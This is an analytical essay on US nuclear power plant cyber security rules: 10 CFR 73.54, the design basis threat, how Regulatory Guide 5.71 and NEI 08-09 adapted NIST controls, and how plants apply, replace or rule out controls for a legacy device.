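# Control Lists and Performance Requirements in Nuclear Cyber Security Rules, and Their Lessons for AI Developers

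## The rule, the guidance and the attacker a plant must withstand

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants in the United States. Since 2009, section 73.54 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.54) has required operators of power reactors to protect their digital systems against cyber attack. The regulation sets the result operators must achieve, which is "high assurance" that the systems behind a plant's safety, security and emergency functions are adequately protected against attackers up to a specified level. The NRC calls that specified attacker the design basis threat (DBT).

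The regulation does not specify how long a password should be or which network cable to unplug, yet operators have met it largely by working through a long catalog of safeguards that the regulator or the industry drew up in advance. The catalog is much the same from plant to plant. This is a little odd, because a plant could complete the list without being able to stop an attacker, and vice versa. Much of the explanation lies in the guidance on how to meet the regulation, and some lies in the regulation's own wording.

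### What the rule requires

The current rule, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* in the Code of Federal Regulations, has eight lettered paragraphs, and the first five contain most of the substance.

Paragraph (a) sets the objective. It covers the computers and networks that serve reactor safety, plant security and emergency preparedness (including outside communications), along with any support equipment whose compromise would harm one of those functions. The operator must prevent attacks from corrupting or exposing data or software, locking people or machines out of systems they need, or disrupting the operation of the equipment.

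Paragraph (b) requires the operator to analyze its systems, identify the assets that need protection, and build a cyber security program around them. This program is part of the plant's physical protection program, which also covers guards and barriers. The NRC's guidance calls such an asset a critical digital asset (CDA), a digital device that the plant must protect because an attack on it could impair safety, security or emergency functions.

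The industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) long disagreed about how many devices the rule should cover. In 2014 Anthony Pietrangelo petitioned the NRC on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, to narrow the rule. He wanted it to cover only systems needed to prevent damage to the reactor core or sabotage of spent fuel, or whose failure would cause a scram, an emergency shutdown of the reactor. He argued that plants were putting safeguards on hundreds to thousands of devices, most of which had no direct connection with sabotage. The NRC denied the petition seven years later. In its notice of denial, *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* (2021), the agency replied that a device can contribute to sabotage indirectly, and that emergency systems belong in the rule because they limit the harm once sabotage has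 happened. It conceded that some devices may need no protection at all. But it said each plant must analyze its own site to settle such cases, including the fax machines, pagers and hand-held calibration tools mentioned in the petition. Plants share a catalog of safeguards, but neither the rule nor the guidance contains a list of devices, so each plant works out for itself what to apply the safeguards to.

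Paragraph (c) requires the program to implement "security controls", which are specified technical or organizational safeguards, such as limiting failed logins or training staff. The program must also provide defense in depth, meaning layers of protection that let the plant detect an attack, respond to it and recover even when one layer fails. It must reduce the effects of attacks that succeed and ensure that the protected assets keep performing their functions. Although the rule is about results, it requires controls as one means of achieving them. It doesn't specify any individual controls, so someone else had to write the list.

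The remaining duties are more administrative. Paragraph (d) requires the operator to train staff and contractors, manage cyber risks, review every modification to a protected asset before making it, and notify the NRC of cyber events. Paragraph (e) requires a cyber security plan in which the operator explains how it will meet the rule given the conditions at its site. The plan must cover how the plant will detect an attack in time, limit the consequences, fix the weakness the attacker used, and restore what the attack damaged.

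### Three ways to write a requirement

Regulators distinguish between kinds of requirement. A prescriptive requirement states what the regulated party must do. For example, a town that wants to stop small children from drowning in private pools could order every owner to put up a fence 1.2 meters high with a self-closing gate. An inspector can check compliance by measuring the fence and testing the gate.

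The town could instead require that no child under five be able to reach the water alone, and let owners choose between a fence, a locked cover and a wall. That is a performance-based requirement, which sets the result and leaves the means open. Or the town could require very little for an ankle-deep paddling pool, but require the owner of a deep pool next to a school to keep out ten-year-olds as well. That would be a consequence-based requirement, which is a performance-based requirement that gets stricter as the harm that a failure (or, in the nuclear case, an attack) could cause increases.

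Like the DBT at a nuclear plant, the child under five in this example sets how capable an intruder the owner has to plan for. If a teenager climbs the fence at night, that is not evidence that the owner broke the second version of the town's rule.

The wording of 10 CFR 73.54 is mostly performance-based. In the 2021 denial, the NRC described paragraph (a) as a "general performance objective", and its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* likewise presents the DBT as a performance-based requirement that lets each plant devise its own defense. Paragraph (c) is slightly more prescriptive because it calls for controls, but it leaves the choice of controls open. Consequences matter mainly in determining which devices the rule covers. A device is covered if an attack on it could impair a protected function, and the rule does not further grade covered devices by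 potential harm. The agency has since written a separate cyber rule for newer reactors, 10 CFR 73.110, and in June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed a general shift of its physical security rules, including cybersecurity, from prescriptive toward performance-based criteria.

### Which documents bind the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued Regulatory Guide 5.71, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities*, in January 2010 as guidance on the rule. It describes one way to meet the rule that the agency's staff accept. One appendix offers a template for the cyber security plan, and two more contain controls, which the NRC adapted from catalogs that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, had published for government and industrial systems. Utility Dive reported that the NRC issued a revised version in February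 2023, with clearer guidance on defense in depth and references to industry methods for identifying CDAs.

The guide is not law. Like the agency's other regulatory guides, it carries a notice that compliance is not required and that the staff will accept a different method if it supports the findings they must make before granting or continuing a license. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, publishes NEI 08-09, a template plan with its own list of controls. An early revision, *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors*, restates the protected functions and prohibited effects almost in the rule's own words. NEI 08-09 has no legal force of its own either, because a trade association cannot bind anyone by publishing a template.

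The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notice that created the rule, *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), required existing operators to submit their cyber security plans as applications to amend their operating licenses. It also made the plan part of each plant's licensing basis, the body of commitments on which the license rests. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Cyber Security*, the staff reviewed each plan, asked for more information where they needed it and, if satisfied, issued a safety evaluation report. The plan then became part of the license, and the NRC could enforce it. An operator needs the agency's approval before making a change that would make the plan less effective. The supporting procedures and site analyses stay at the plant, and the NRC does not approve them in advance, but its inspectors can examine them.

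This arrangement explains much of the puzzle. Operators do not have to follow the guide or the template, but an operator that includes one of their lists in its plan and wins approval takes on the list as a license commitment, which an inspector can cite. An operator with a different method would have to persuade the staff that it delivers high assurance, when the staff have already declared another method acceptable. The NRC also encourages operators to use the NIST standards by writing in the guide that licensees "should adopt" them. The law allows alternatives, but a utility's lawyers would understandably be reluctant to try them.

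### How the rule came about

The cyber requirements grew out of the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. In February 2002 the NRC ordered plants to address certain cyber vulnerabilities, including, according to a later NRC guide, access by modem. A second order, in April 2003, added cyber characteristics to the DBT. In October 2004 the NRC published a self-assessment method, which NEI used to develop a voluntary program called NEI 04-04. NRC staff accepted the program as an interim measure in December 2005, when there was no comprehensive cyber regulation to judge it against. A draft regulation followed in 2006, as one paragraph of a larger rule on physical security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) added cyber attack to the public text of the DBT. The final rule of March 2009 gave cyber security its own section, partly so that the NRC could later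 extend it to other kinds of facility and partly because, as the NRC later recalled, the work requires expertise that a guard force might not have. Operators had to submit their plans by November 23, 2009, some weeks before Regulatory Guide 5.71 came out. Inspections began in 2013, and by 2016 the NRC had completed a first round at every plant.

### The attacker

The requirements above are measured against the DBT, since "high assurance" means little until someone specifies the attacker. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the DBT in 10 CFR 73.1, *Purpose and scope*. Its full entry for the digital attacker is "A cyber attack," but it describes the physical attackers in detail. They are well trained, willing to die, and armed with automatic weapons and explosives. They can come by land or water, in one group or several, and may have active help from an insider or coordinate their assault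 with a vehicle bomb.

The NRC's 2007 notice adds a little detail, explaining the term as a capability to exploit weaknesses in a site's computers and communications so as to alter or destroy data and code, deny access to systems, and stop a computer and the equipment it controls from working. This describes what the attacker is trying to do, but omits what a defender would most want to know: the attacker's skill, budget and patience, and whether the attacker knows of software flaws that nobody else has discovered.

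The agency said more about how it sets the level. Its staff look at tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for, and law enforcement and intelligence agencies comment on the result. The agency does not aim for the worst case, arguing that there is no end to the attacks one can imagine. It caps the level at the largest adversary that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. Several commenters suspected that this cap was a way of keeping costs down. The NRC denied that cost plays any part in setting the DBT, but acknowledged that it may weigh the relative costs of different methods when it advises plants on implementation.

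It defended the ceiling largely on the grounds that private guards may not own the weapons soldiers use, so it would be unreasonable to require plants to withstand an attacker whom only soldiers could stop. This argument makes sense for air-defense missiles, but it is harder to say what limit it implies for software, because the legal limits on guards' weapons have no obvious counterpart in the defense of a computer network.

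Under 10 CFR 50.13, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), an applicant for a reactor license also need not take measures specifically to protect the plant against "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The provision dates from a time of concern that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. The NRC's new framework for licensing advanced reactors repeats the exclusion in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts*.

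In 2007 the NRC stated that the design basis threat (DBT) is a range of attacks and capabilities, whatever the identity, sponsorship or nationality of the people behind them. It also stated that an attack beyond the DBT and an attack by an enemy of the state are separate concepts. Industry commenters had argued that any escalation of the DBT would conflict with the 1967 provision, which excludes attacks by enemies of the state, but the agency disagreed. The NRC had roughly criminals and terrorists in mind, rather than governments, but the law does not draw that line, because the 1967 exclusion also covers an enemy who is an "other person".

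The distinction matters in practice for cyber attacks because an engineer who finds malicious code on a maintenance laptop may never learn who wrote it. A control that the plant needs against the DBT remains mandatory even if it would also hinder a foreign intelligence service, but the plant does not have to build additional defenses aimed specifically at such a service.

The NRC keeps the details of the attacker's assumed capabilities secret, because publishing them would show attackers what a plant has prepared for. They are set out in its adversary characteristics documents, which contain classified material or Safeguards Information, a category of sensitive security information that the agency shares only with cleared people who need to know it. These documents count as guidance, so the NRC can revise them as the threat changes without amending the regulation, provided that the changes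 stay within the scope of the regulation's text. Some commenters in the 2007 rulemaking called this secret lawmaking and complained that NEI had seen the drafts while the public had not. The NRC answered that everything legally binding is in the published rule, and that NEI had the necessary clearance and a need to know, as did the states of New Jersey and Illinois, which also saw the drafts.

The secrecy may be justified, but it means that very few people can read the description of the attacker whom the public controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71 are supposed to stop. In public, the NRC offers only the general argument that the NIST catalogs rest on well-understood threats and countermeasures. That is a reason to expect the controls to do some good, but outsiders cannot tell from anything the agency has published whether they would stop the attacker in the classified documents.

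## The two control lists: Regulatory Guide 5.71 and NEI 08-09

The NRC keeps the attacker's capabilities secret, but it publishes its list of controls and a fairly detailed account of how it put the list together. The contractor MAR, Incorporated prepared that account, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cyber Security Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Power Reactors*, which the NRC published in November 2014 as NUREG/CR-7141. Most of the controls in Regulatory Guide 5.71 come from a catalog written for federal agencies' computers. NUREG/CR-7141 pairs the guide's controls with their federal originals and gives a reason for most of the differences. It came out almost five years after the guide, so some of the reasons may be neater than the original discussions.

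### The federal catalog

NIST Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53) is a catalog of security controls for federal information systems. NIST sorts the controls into families, such as access control, maintenance and incident response, and gives each control a code. AC-7, for example, is in the access control family and covers unsuccessful login attempts. A control starts with a basic statement of what the organization must do, followed by numbered "enhancements" that make it stricter. Many controls also contain blanks for the agency to fill in, such as the "organization-defined frequency" of scans for malicious software.

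An agency applies only part of the catalog. It first works out how much harm would follow if a system leaked its data, if someone altered the data, or if the system stopped working. That potential harm, not who might attack, determines whether the agency starts from the low, moderate or high baseline, each of which is a ready-made selection of controls. The agency then adjusts the selection to its own circumstances.

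The NRC took the first step for every plant by designating all systems under 10 CFR 73.54 as high impact. It then built its list from the high baseline in Revision 3 of the catalog. A hand-held calibration tool that counts as a CDA was therefore initially subject to the same list of controls as the equipment that shuts down the reactor, although the industry later obtained lighter treatment for less important devices.

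The NRC had to fit an information technology catalog to pumps, valves and reactor instruments before the main federal advice on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical machinery, was settled. When it began writing its guide in late 2008, Revision 3 was still a draft, and so was SP 800-82, NIST's guide to the security of industrial control systems. NIST finished Revision 3 in August 2009 and included an appendix on adapting the controls to such systems. The Department of Homeland Security published its own catalog of controls for them a month later. NIST did not finish SP 800-82 until June 2011, about seventeen months after the NRC had issued its guide.

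To do this, specialists in plant operations and digital instrumentation from the NRC, the nuclear industry and the private sector examined each control in the high baseline. They could keep it with little or no change, rewrite it for plant conditions, or leave it to an existing NRC regulation that already did the same job. They could also drop it if nobody could implement it as written on plant equipment or if it concerned something the NRC had no power to regulate.

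The specialists chose among these outcomes by asking whether a control suited the plant and whether the NRC needed it and could require it. Those are sensible questions, and a list that starts from the strictest federal baseline is unlikely to omit much. But the questions don't address whether a control would stop the attacker in the DBT, and NUREG/CR-7141 doesn't describe comparing the list with the classified description of that attacker.

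### What the NRC left out

A count of the appendices to NUREG/CR-7141 gives 148 NIST controls with a full counterpart in the nuclear framework, eight with a partial counterpart and 22 with none. (The sorting isn't perfectly tidy, since the control on emergency power shutoff appears under both "full" and "partial".)

In thirteen cases, the full counterpart to a NIST control is another NRC regulation rather than a control in the guide. For example, the NRC's fire protection rules cover emergency lighting, and its rules on who may enter a plant unescorted cover staff screening. Anyone who compared the two lists line by line might wrongly conclude that reactor operators need not screen their staff.

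The NRC omitted the 22 controls without a counterpart for different reasons. Some govern activities that the NRC would rather plants avoid. NIST has controls for remote access and for maintenance over a network, but the NRC prohibits remote access to CDAs at the highest security levels of a plant and discourages remote maintenance, so it saw little point in rules for doing these things safely. This reasoning is less convincing for "concurrent session control", which concerns one user being logged in several times at once. The NRC left this control out because it judged that allowing concurrent sessions posed an unacceptable risk. But the control is an obvious way to restrict them, and in its explanation the NRC doesn't name another control that does so.

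Other controls could have made a plant less safe. One NIST control is for disconnecting network sessions, but plants often keep these open for long periods so that staff can monitor safety systems, and a disconnection could interfere with the safety function. For similar reasons, the NRC left out an enhancement that would have required people to collect certain login credentials in person from a designated official, since it might be hard to bring the right people together during an emergency.

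A third group of controls doesn't fit a nuclear plant. Plant control devices don't receive email, so the NRC dropped spam protection. It dropped the requirement for an alternate processing site because a plant cannot move its reactor, and has a backup shutdown panel outside the control room instead. The NRC also dropped NIST's separate control for users from outside the organization because contractors go through the same background checks, fingerprinting and drug tests as employees.

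Finally, NUREG/CR-7141 attributes six of the omissions to "regulatory constraints". Most of these are harmless, since a private utility has no reason to complete federal capital planning forms or to align its computers with the Federal Enterprise Architecture. But one of the omitted controls covers software usage, mainly unlicensed copying. The NRC left it out because managing software usage was outside its authority, even though it acknowledged that the practices the control deals with can introduce vulnerabilities into a CDA's environment.

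Several of the omissions also depend on the plant keeping its devices isolated. The guide combines its controls with a defensive architecture that sorts devices into security levels and separates the most important ones from less trusted networks. If nothing outside can reach a device, it needs no spam filter and no procedure for remote login. Leaving these controls out is reasonable, but if the isolation fails, the plant will lack some of the controls that a federal agency would still have.

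### What the NRC added

The guide also contains 23 controls for which NUREG/CR-7141 found no match in the NIST baseline. Eight of them are controls that, according to the NRC, NIST had withdrawn. One of these eight calls for showing users when someone last logged in to their account, so that they can notice an intruder. Another calls for varied hardware and software, so that a single flaw does not affect every machine.

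A few of the remaining additions deal with the peculiarities of industrial equipment. Some devices cannot require a password because of technical or operational limitations. For these, one control requires other safeguards that keep unauthorized people away from the device and let the plant trace each action to a particular person. Control equipment also often uses a manufacturer's own protocol, which outsiders may be unable to inspect. Another control aims to keep such protocols out of the CDA environment when they could compromise security. If a supplier's service agreement forbids the plant from installing security software on the supplier's product, the plant must deal with the weakness in some other way.

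Most of the others are general precautions that would also suit an ordinary office network, such as intrusion detection software, tighter file permissions, and disabling unused hardware connections. Operators must validate a software developer's security tests. Another control gives the most important functions priority in using shared resources such as network bandwidth, so that a minor process cannot deprive an important one of them.

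NUREG/CR-7141 justifies each addition by naming a threat. The threats are mostly general, such as the failure to detect misuse of someone's login or the exhaustion of a shared resource, and they would be much the same whether the attacker were an amateur or a well-funded team. This makes the list useful against a broad range of attackers, but it is hard to tell how capable an attacker it can stop.

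### One control, before and after

The control on malicious software shows how the wording changed. In SP 800-53 it is SI-3, "malicious code protection", which requires an organization to place protection at the entry and exit points of its systems and on workstations, servers and mobile devices. The organization must update the protection whenever new releases appear and scan its systems periodically, at a frequency it chooses. It also chooses whether the software should block malicious code, quarantine it, alert an administrator or do something else, and it must deal with false alarms. Three enhancements apply in the high baseline: the organization must manage the protection centrally, the system must install updates automatically, and ordinary users must be unable to bypass the protection.

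In the guide this became C.3.3. The NRC kept the basic structure of NIST's version but filled in the blanks. Scans must take place weekly, and the plant must disinfect and quarantine infected files. The plant must also use products from more than one vendor, in case one misses something. The NRC added two requirements about physical access. Users may not introduce unauthorized removable media, and the plant must disable any USB ports and similar interfaces that a device doesn't need. Scans and protective software apply to the CDAs themselves only "if applicable", presumably because some control devices cannot run such software.

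The NRC reversed one NIST requirement. NIST calls for protective software to update itself, but the guide allows a CDA to receive updates only when a privileged user directs it to, and that person must first assess the proposed update. A late update is a concern for an office computer, but in a plant, an unexamined change to the software on a working control system is probably the greater concern.

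The NRC also changed the grammar of NIST's controls. NIST instructs federal agencies by writing that "the organization" does something. The guide instead uses a bracketed placeholder for the operator's name and says that the operator has established the protection or carries out the scans. An operator that copies the control into its cyber security plan is therefore making a statement about itself, which is closer to a promise than an instruction.

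Many of the other rewritten controls also rely less on automation and more on people and physical barriers. The control on confidential transmissions calls for encryption, but some CDAs cannot encrypt anything. In such cases the plant may use other measures instead, but it must take all of them: restrict who can get to the device, record their visits, check for tampering through measures such as guard patrols and inspection of seals, and ensure that everyone with access is qualified and trustworthy. Replacing encryption with physical security and vetted staff makes some sense inside a guarded plant, though it would be strange for a bank's website.

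Regulatory Guide 5.71 changed NIST's recovery control because of reactor safety. NIST's high baseline calls for an organization to be able to restore a damaged system from a clean copy within a set time. A nuclear operator may need approval from its senior management and the NRC before restarting safety equipment after a disruption, depending on how serious the problem was. The guide omits the time limit and requires the operator to test the recovered device before returning it to normal service.

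Regulatory Guide 5.71 requires passwords that "cannot be found in a dictionary" and suggests how often to change them, for example every 30 days for workstations and every three months for devices in a plant's vital area, which houses the equipment most important to public safety. The more important devices get the longer interval, perhaps because fewer people can reach them. NUREG/CR-7141 cites these intervals as satisfying NIST's requirement for limits on password lifetimes, but elsewhere in the same explanation it argues that the plant's physical security adequately compensates for the absence of such limits. It also notes, without giving a reason, that the NRC did not adopt NIST's ban on reusing old passwords.

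Sometimes the rewriting lost more than the official comparison shows. NIST's control on fixing software flaws has an enhancement that requires the organization to measure how long each repair takes and compare the result with a benchmark. The guide is thorough about testing, requiring the plant to test corrections before installing them and to scan the device afterwards. But it replaces the benchmark with the word "expeditiously", so an inspector has no set time to compare repairs with and can only argue with the operator about whether they were fast enough. The NRC nevertheless described the NIST control as fully addressed apart from its automated tools.

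NIST requires organizations to protect emergency power switches from unauthorized use. Existing NRC regulations deal with the switches mainly as a matter of reactor safety, and NUREG/CR-7141 acknowledges finding nothing in them that requires such protection at every location with CDAs. It also points out that NIST's requirement for safe and easy access makes little sense in parts of a plant that the operator deliberately keeps hard to enter.

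### The same controls under stricter management

Along with the controls, NIST publishes a Risk Management Framework for federal agencies. An agency following its six steps categorizes a system, selects controls, implements them, assesses whether they work, formally authorizes the system to operate, and then monitors it. The NRC adopted much of this framework, including continuous monitoring, but removed two kinds of discretion.

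The first concerns likelihood. A federal agency may consider how severe and how probable an attack would be, and may spend less on defending against improbable ones. Neither the rule nor the guide gives a plant operator that option. The NRC has already decided which attacker the plant must be able to withstand at all times, and it does not consider estimating the chance of an attack to be the operator's job.

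The second concerns who may accept a risk. In the federal system, a senior official can accept a remaining weakness and authorize the system. At a nuclear plant, a qualified senior leader may suspend a security measure only in an emergency, when public health and safety immediately require it. The NRC reviews any other decision about acceptable cyber risk through licensing and inspection.

Standards for the electricity grid offer another comparison. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity transmission, had required grid operators to follow cyber standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). At first it exempted facilities regulated by the NRC, which left a gap, because some of a nuclear plant's equipment serves the grid and not reactor safety. A later order closed the gap but created a potential overlap between the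 two regulators. They then agreed that the NRC's cyber rules would cover the generating side of the plant as well. NUREG/CR-7141 lists a counterpart in the NRC's framework for every NERC requirement except the one on exceptions to security policy. The NRC's guidance doesn't provide for exceptions. (NERC's board has since approved dropping that requirement too.)

Almost identical wording can therefore bind a nuclear operator more tightly than a federal agency. The operator has to implement the control, replace it with an equally protective measure, or demonstrate that the attack pathway doesn't exist. The guide also includes a small performance-based requirement that, whichever option the operator picks, the threats and attack routes associated with the control must be "eliminated or mitigated". But this test applies to one control at a time, so a plant could pass it 147 times without anyone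 having asked what a capable attacker would do with the weaknesses that remained.

### The industry's version

Revision 6 of the Nuclear Energy Institute's NEI 08-09, the current version, appeared in April 2010. This was three months after Regulatory Guide 5.71, according to a chronology by Drake (2026), a cyber security specialist at Sandia National Laboratories. NEI 08-09 contains a template for a cyber security plan, with blanks for site-specific details, and a set of controls that the operator commits to address. The NRC reviewed Revision 6 at the institute's request and determined in 2010 that a plan based on the template was an acceptable way to comply with 10 CFR 73.54.

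The deadline for submitting plans had passed by then, so the plans that operators first submitted cannot have followed the final text of either document. Operators whose plans are now based on Revision 6 must have revised them later to match it.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) found that Regulatory Guide 5.71 and NEI 08-09 each identify 147 technical, operational and management controls. Technical controls are mostly functions of the equipment, such as locking a session or recording who logged in. Operational and management controls are things people do, such as training staff, planning for incidents and buying from trustworthy suppliers. Counting the section numbers that NUREG/CR-7141 cites from the original guide gives the same total, with 71 technical controls and 76 operational and management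 controls, if the defensive strategy and defense in depth count as one control each.

In January 2026 the United States had 55 operating nuclear plants with 94 reactors. The auditors found that one plant had based its cyber security plan on Regulatory Guide 5.71 and the other 54 had used Revision 6 of NEI 08-09.

| | Regulatory Guide 5.71 | NEI 08-09 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | NRC staff | Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association |
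| Legal use | Voluntary guidance on one method the staff accept | Voluntary template that the NRC has found acceptable |
| When it binds an operator | When the operator's approved plan includes it | When the operator's approved plan includes it |
| Structure | Plan template, technical controls, and operational and management controls | Plan template with the same three kinds of controls |
| Number of controls | 147 | 147 |
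| Operating plants using it | 1 | 54 |
| Alternatives to a listed control | Equal or better protection, or proof that the attack pathway is absent | The same |
| Version in use | Revision 1, February 2023 | Revision 6, April 2010 |
| Newer text | Draft Revision 2, June 2026 | Revision 7, April 2025 |

For most purposes, the choice between the two documents makes little difference. Both have the same number of controls of the same three kinds, and an approved plan must address all the controls in whichever document it follows. The 54 plants that use their own trade association's list are not following a less strict one than the government's.

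The more important difference is in how each document changes. The NRC can revise its guide at any time, but a revision doesn't change the plans operators already have. Only one operating plant based its plan on the guide, so even a thorough revision would reach the rest of the fleet only if the industry changed its template and operators then changed their plans, or if the NRC required the changes some other way. In practice, the industry's list, completed in April 2010, matters most in American nuclear cyber security.

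The understanding of what the template requires has changed, although its wording has not. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the industry later issued addenda to Revision 6 to clarify how operators should implement the controls. A separate industry document, NEI 13-10, streamlined how operators apply them to many CDAs. The inspector general found that operators and inspectors still disagree about what the controls require, and in June 2026 recommended that the NRC issue supplemental guidance on how operators should implement them.

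### Revisions since 2010

The NRC says it reviews its regulatory guides about every ten years, and more often if an emerging issue affects one. The first revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71 took thirteen years. The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2018) invited comments on a first draft that August and said the draft drew on operating experience, early inspections and the agency's process for answering frequently asked questions about security. A second NRC notice of the same name (2022) invited comments on a reworked draft that March. The NRC's notice of issuance (2023) announced the final version that February.

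Revision 1 narrowed the guide's title from "nuclear facilities" to "nuclear power reactors" and took account of newer guidance from NIST and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The NRC also cited new technology, new regulations and lessons from cyber attacks in the United States and abroad as reasons for the changes. Revision 1 came thirteen years after the original, and for three of those years operators were still preparing for their first inspections. By the time it appeared, the NRC had already finished checking that plants had fully implemented their existing plans. According to the inspector general, those checks ran from 2017 to 2021, and NRC inspectors noted that most programs had not changed significantly since.

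On June 23, 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) released draft guide DG-5085, the proposed Revision 2 of Regulatory Guide 5.71. It is one of thirteen drafts in the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026), which accompany a proposal to make the agency's security rules less prescriptive. The comment period for the whole package ended on July 27. The NRC estimated that the package, which also covers matters such as drug testing and the storage of spent fuel, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. The estimate doesn't separate out the cyber guide, so it gives little indication of how much work a shorter or more flexible list would save.

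The industry has also revised its template, and the proposal's reference list includes Revision 7 of NEI 08-09, dated April 2025. Revision 6 mattered in practice because the NRC found it acceptable, and inclusion in a reference list is not such a finding. The inspector general's audit, published more than a year after Revision 7's date, still names Revision 6 as the version that the NRC endorses and that the 54 plants used.

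A third option may eventually come from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry and is working on a guide to developing cyber security programs. In slides, EPRI (2026) describes the guide as risk-informed, performance-based, and suitable for any type of reactor and any national regulator, and mentions replacing NEI 08-09 and Regulatory Guide 5.71. The guide is intended both for new reactors and for existing ones undergoing major digital upgrades. An operator of an existing plant would still have to weigh the appeal of a more flexible method against the trouble of changing a plan that the NRC has already approved and that the plant's staff have spent more than a decade learning to follow.

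## How a listed control is applied to a device, replaced or ruled out

Suppose a plant has a controller from the early 1990s that opens and closes a valve in a backup cooling system. The controller sits in a locked cabinet, has no network link and cannot require a password. Technicians attach a service laptop to it during refueling outages to check its settings. The plant has already identified the controller as a CDA, so for this device it must now go through the 147 controls in its cyber security plan and record what it will do about each.

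The example is invented, but such limitations are common. In Addendum 1 to the NEI 08-09 template, NEI (2017) reported that most CDAs in a plant cannot support centralized management of user accounts, or enough accounts for each maintenance worker to have their own. No plant could comply if every control were mandatory exactly as written.

### Apply, replace or rule out

Section 3.1.6 of the template lets the operator choose among three responses to each control. The simplest is "Implementing the cyber security controls in Appendices D and E", which list the template's controls. The operator does what the control requires and does not have to show that it makes the particular device safer.

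The operator can instead use an alternative control. Under the 2010 wording, the alternative had to "eliminate" the attack vector (the way an attacker could exploit a weakness in the device) that the listed control addresses. The operator also had to document its reasons and confirm by analysis that the alternative would "provide the same or greater cyber security protection as the corresponding cyber security control".

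The operator can also leave the control out if it analyzes the control and documents a justification "demonstrating the attack vector does not exist". Under the plan, operators should not apply a control that would harm a safety, security or emergency function, and should use an alternative instead.

In 2017 NEI loosened the wording on alternatives. An alternative now only has to mitigate the consequences of the attack vector, not eliminate it. The analysis only has to find that the alternative mitigates the threat the listed control was meant to address, not that it gives "the same or greater" protection. NEI called these changes editorial, arguing that attack vectors always exist and controls can only mitigate them. But it also complained that the old wording excluded measures that would have given adequate protection, which suggests that the new wording allows measures the old wording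 did not. The claim that attack vectors always exist is also hard to reconcile with the provision for ruling out a control, which NEI kept and which requires showing that an attack vector does not exist.

For a control like the locked cabinet, the plant would have had to argue under the old wording that the lock is at least as good as a password, but now it has to argue that the lock mitigates the threat, with no stated minimum. Operators may adopt the new wording if they confirm that it doesn't make their plan less effective. Some may not have done so, since NEI's *Ongoing Monitoring and Assessment* (2023) still gives separate instructions for plans with the old and new wording.

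### The five attack pathways

In 2017 and 2018, NRC inspectors found that operators had not always documented their alternatives well enough for an independent reader to conclude that the alternative dealt with the threat. The inspectors therefore had trouble telling an unprotected device from a protected one with poor paperwork. NEI (2018) responded with Addendum 7, which starts from five attack pathways. It takes its screening questions from the NRC's significance determination process, which the agency uses to judge how serious an inspection finding is.

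| Attack pathway | What the screening questions ask | Answer for the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Can people without access authorization reach and manipulate the device? | No, if the plant controls the cabinet key |
| Supply chain | Does the plant install vendor updates untested, allow the vendor unsecured remote access, or skip purchasing requirements in its plan? | No, if the plant follows its plan |
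| Portable media and devices | Can anyone connect storage media or a portable computer to the device? | Yes, the service laptop |
| Wired communications | Does the device have a network connection, a modem line or a serial link to another computer? | No, apart from the laptop |
| Wireless communications | Does the device have an enabled wireless adapter, including infrared? | No |

To justify an alternative, the operator answers these questions and works out what protection the listed control would have given along the relevant pathways. It then explains how the alternative, perhaps combined with other controls, deals with the same threats. To rule a control out, it uses the questions to show that the threat cannot reach the device. In both cases the operator adds the explanation to the device's assessment record.

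The questions are useful, but they don't all apply the same kind of test. The portable media questions are about what is physically possible, so the answer for the controller is "yes" however carefully the plant looks after its laptop. The supply chain questions are mostly about whether the plant is breaking its own plan, so the answer for a plant that follows its plan is "no" even if an attacker has broken into a supplier. The physical access question excludes people with access authorization. This exclusion is significant because the DBT includes attackers with inside help, and an insider would probably have authorization. Plants have other programs for insiders, such as background checks, but an attacker within the DBT might still be able to open the cabinet when the answer in the first row is "no".

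In December 2018, NEI asked the NRC to endorse Addendum 7. In slides from the following March, Lee (2019), a member of the NRC's cyber security staff, asked NEI to limit the guidance to controls that lacked clear directions on when and how to use alternatives, and to bring its discussion of alternatives into line with Addendum 1. Lee also asked NEI to delete all references to inspection procedures and to the significance determination process, the source of the pathway questions. For controls that an operator ruled out, Lee wanted the guidance to focus on why each one did not apply.

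A marked-up copy of NEI (2018) contains edits along these lines, probably by NRC staff. One would require the operator to show how an alternative meets the security objective of the original control. Another would let the operator rule out controls for a function the device lacks, such as wireless communication, only if an attacker could not introduce that function by compromising the device. For example, a plant may have switched off a device's Bluetooth chip. The original question covers only an "enabled" adapter, so the plant can answer "no". Under the edited text, the plant would also have to consider whether malicious software could switch the chip back on.

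In the slides, Lee neither accepts nor rejects the addendum, and it is unclear whether the NRC ever endorsed a final version. It did endorse at least one earlier addendum, in *Endorsement of Addendum 3, Dated August 2017, to NEI 08-09* (2017).

### Three controls for one controller

The plant can apply the control on portable media and mobile devices as written. The plant restricts who may use the service laptop, documents each use, and scans the laptop for malicious software before anyone connects it to the controller. The controller's age does not matter because these steps involve the laptop and the people who handle it.

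The plant can rule out the control on wireless access because the controller has no radio and no software could give it one. That justification would pass even the stricter test in the marked-up addendum. It takes only a few lines to write and remains valid until somebody modifies the device.

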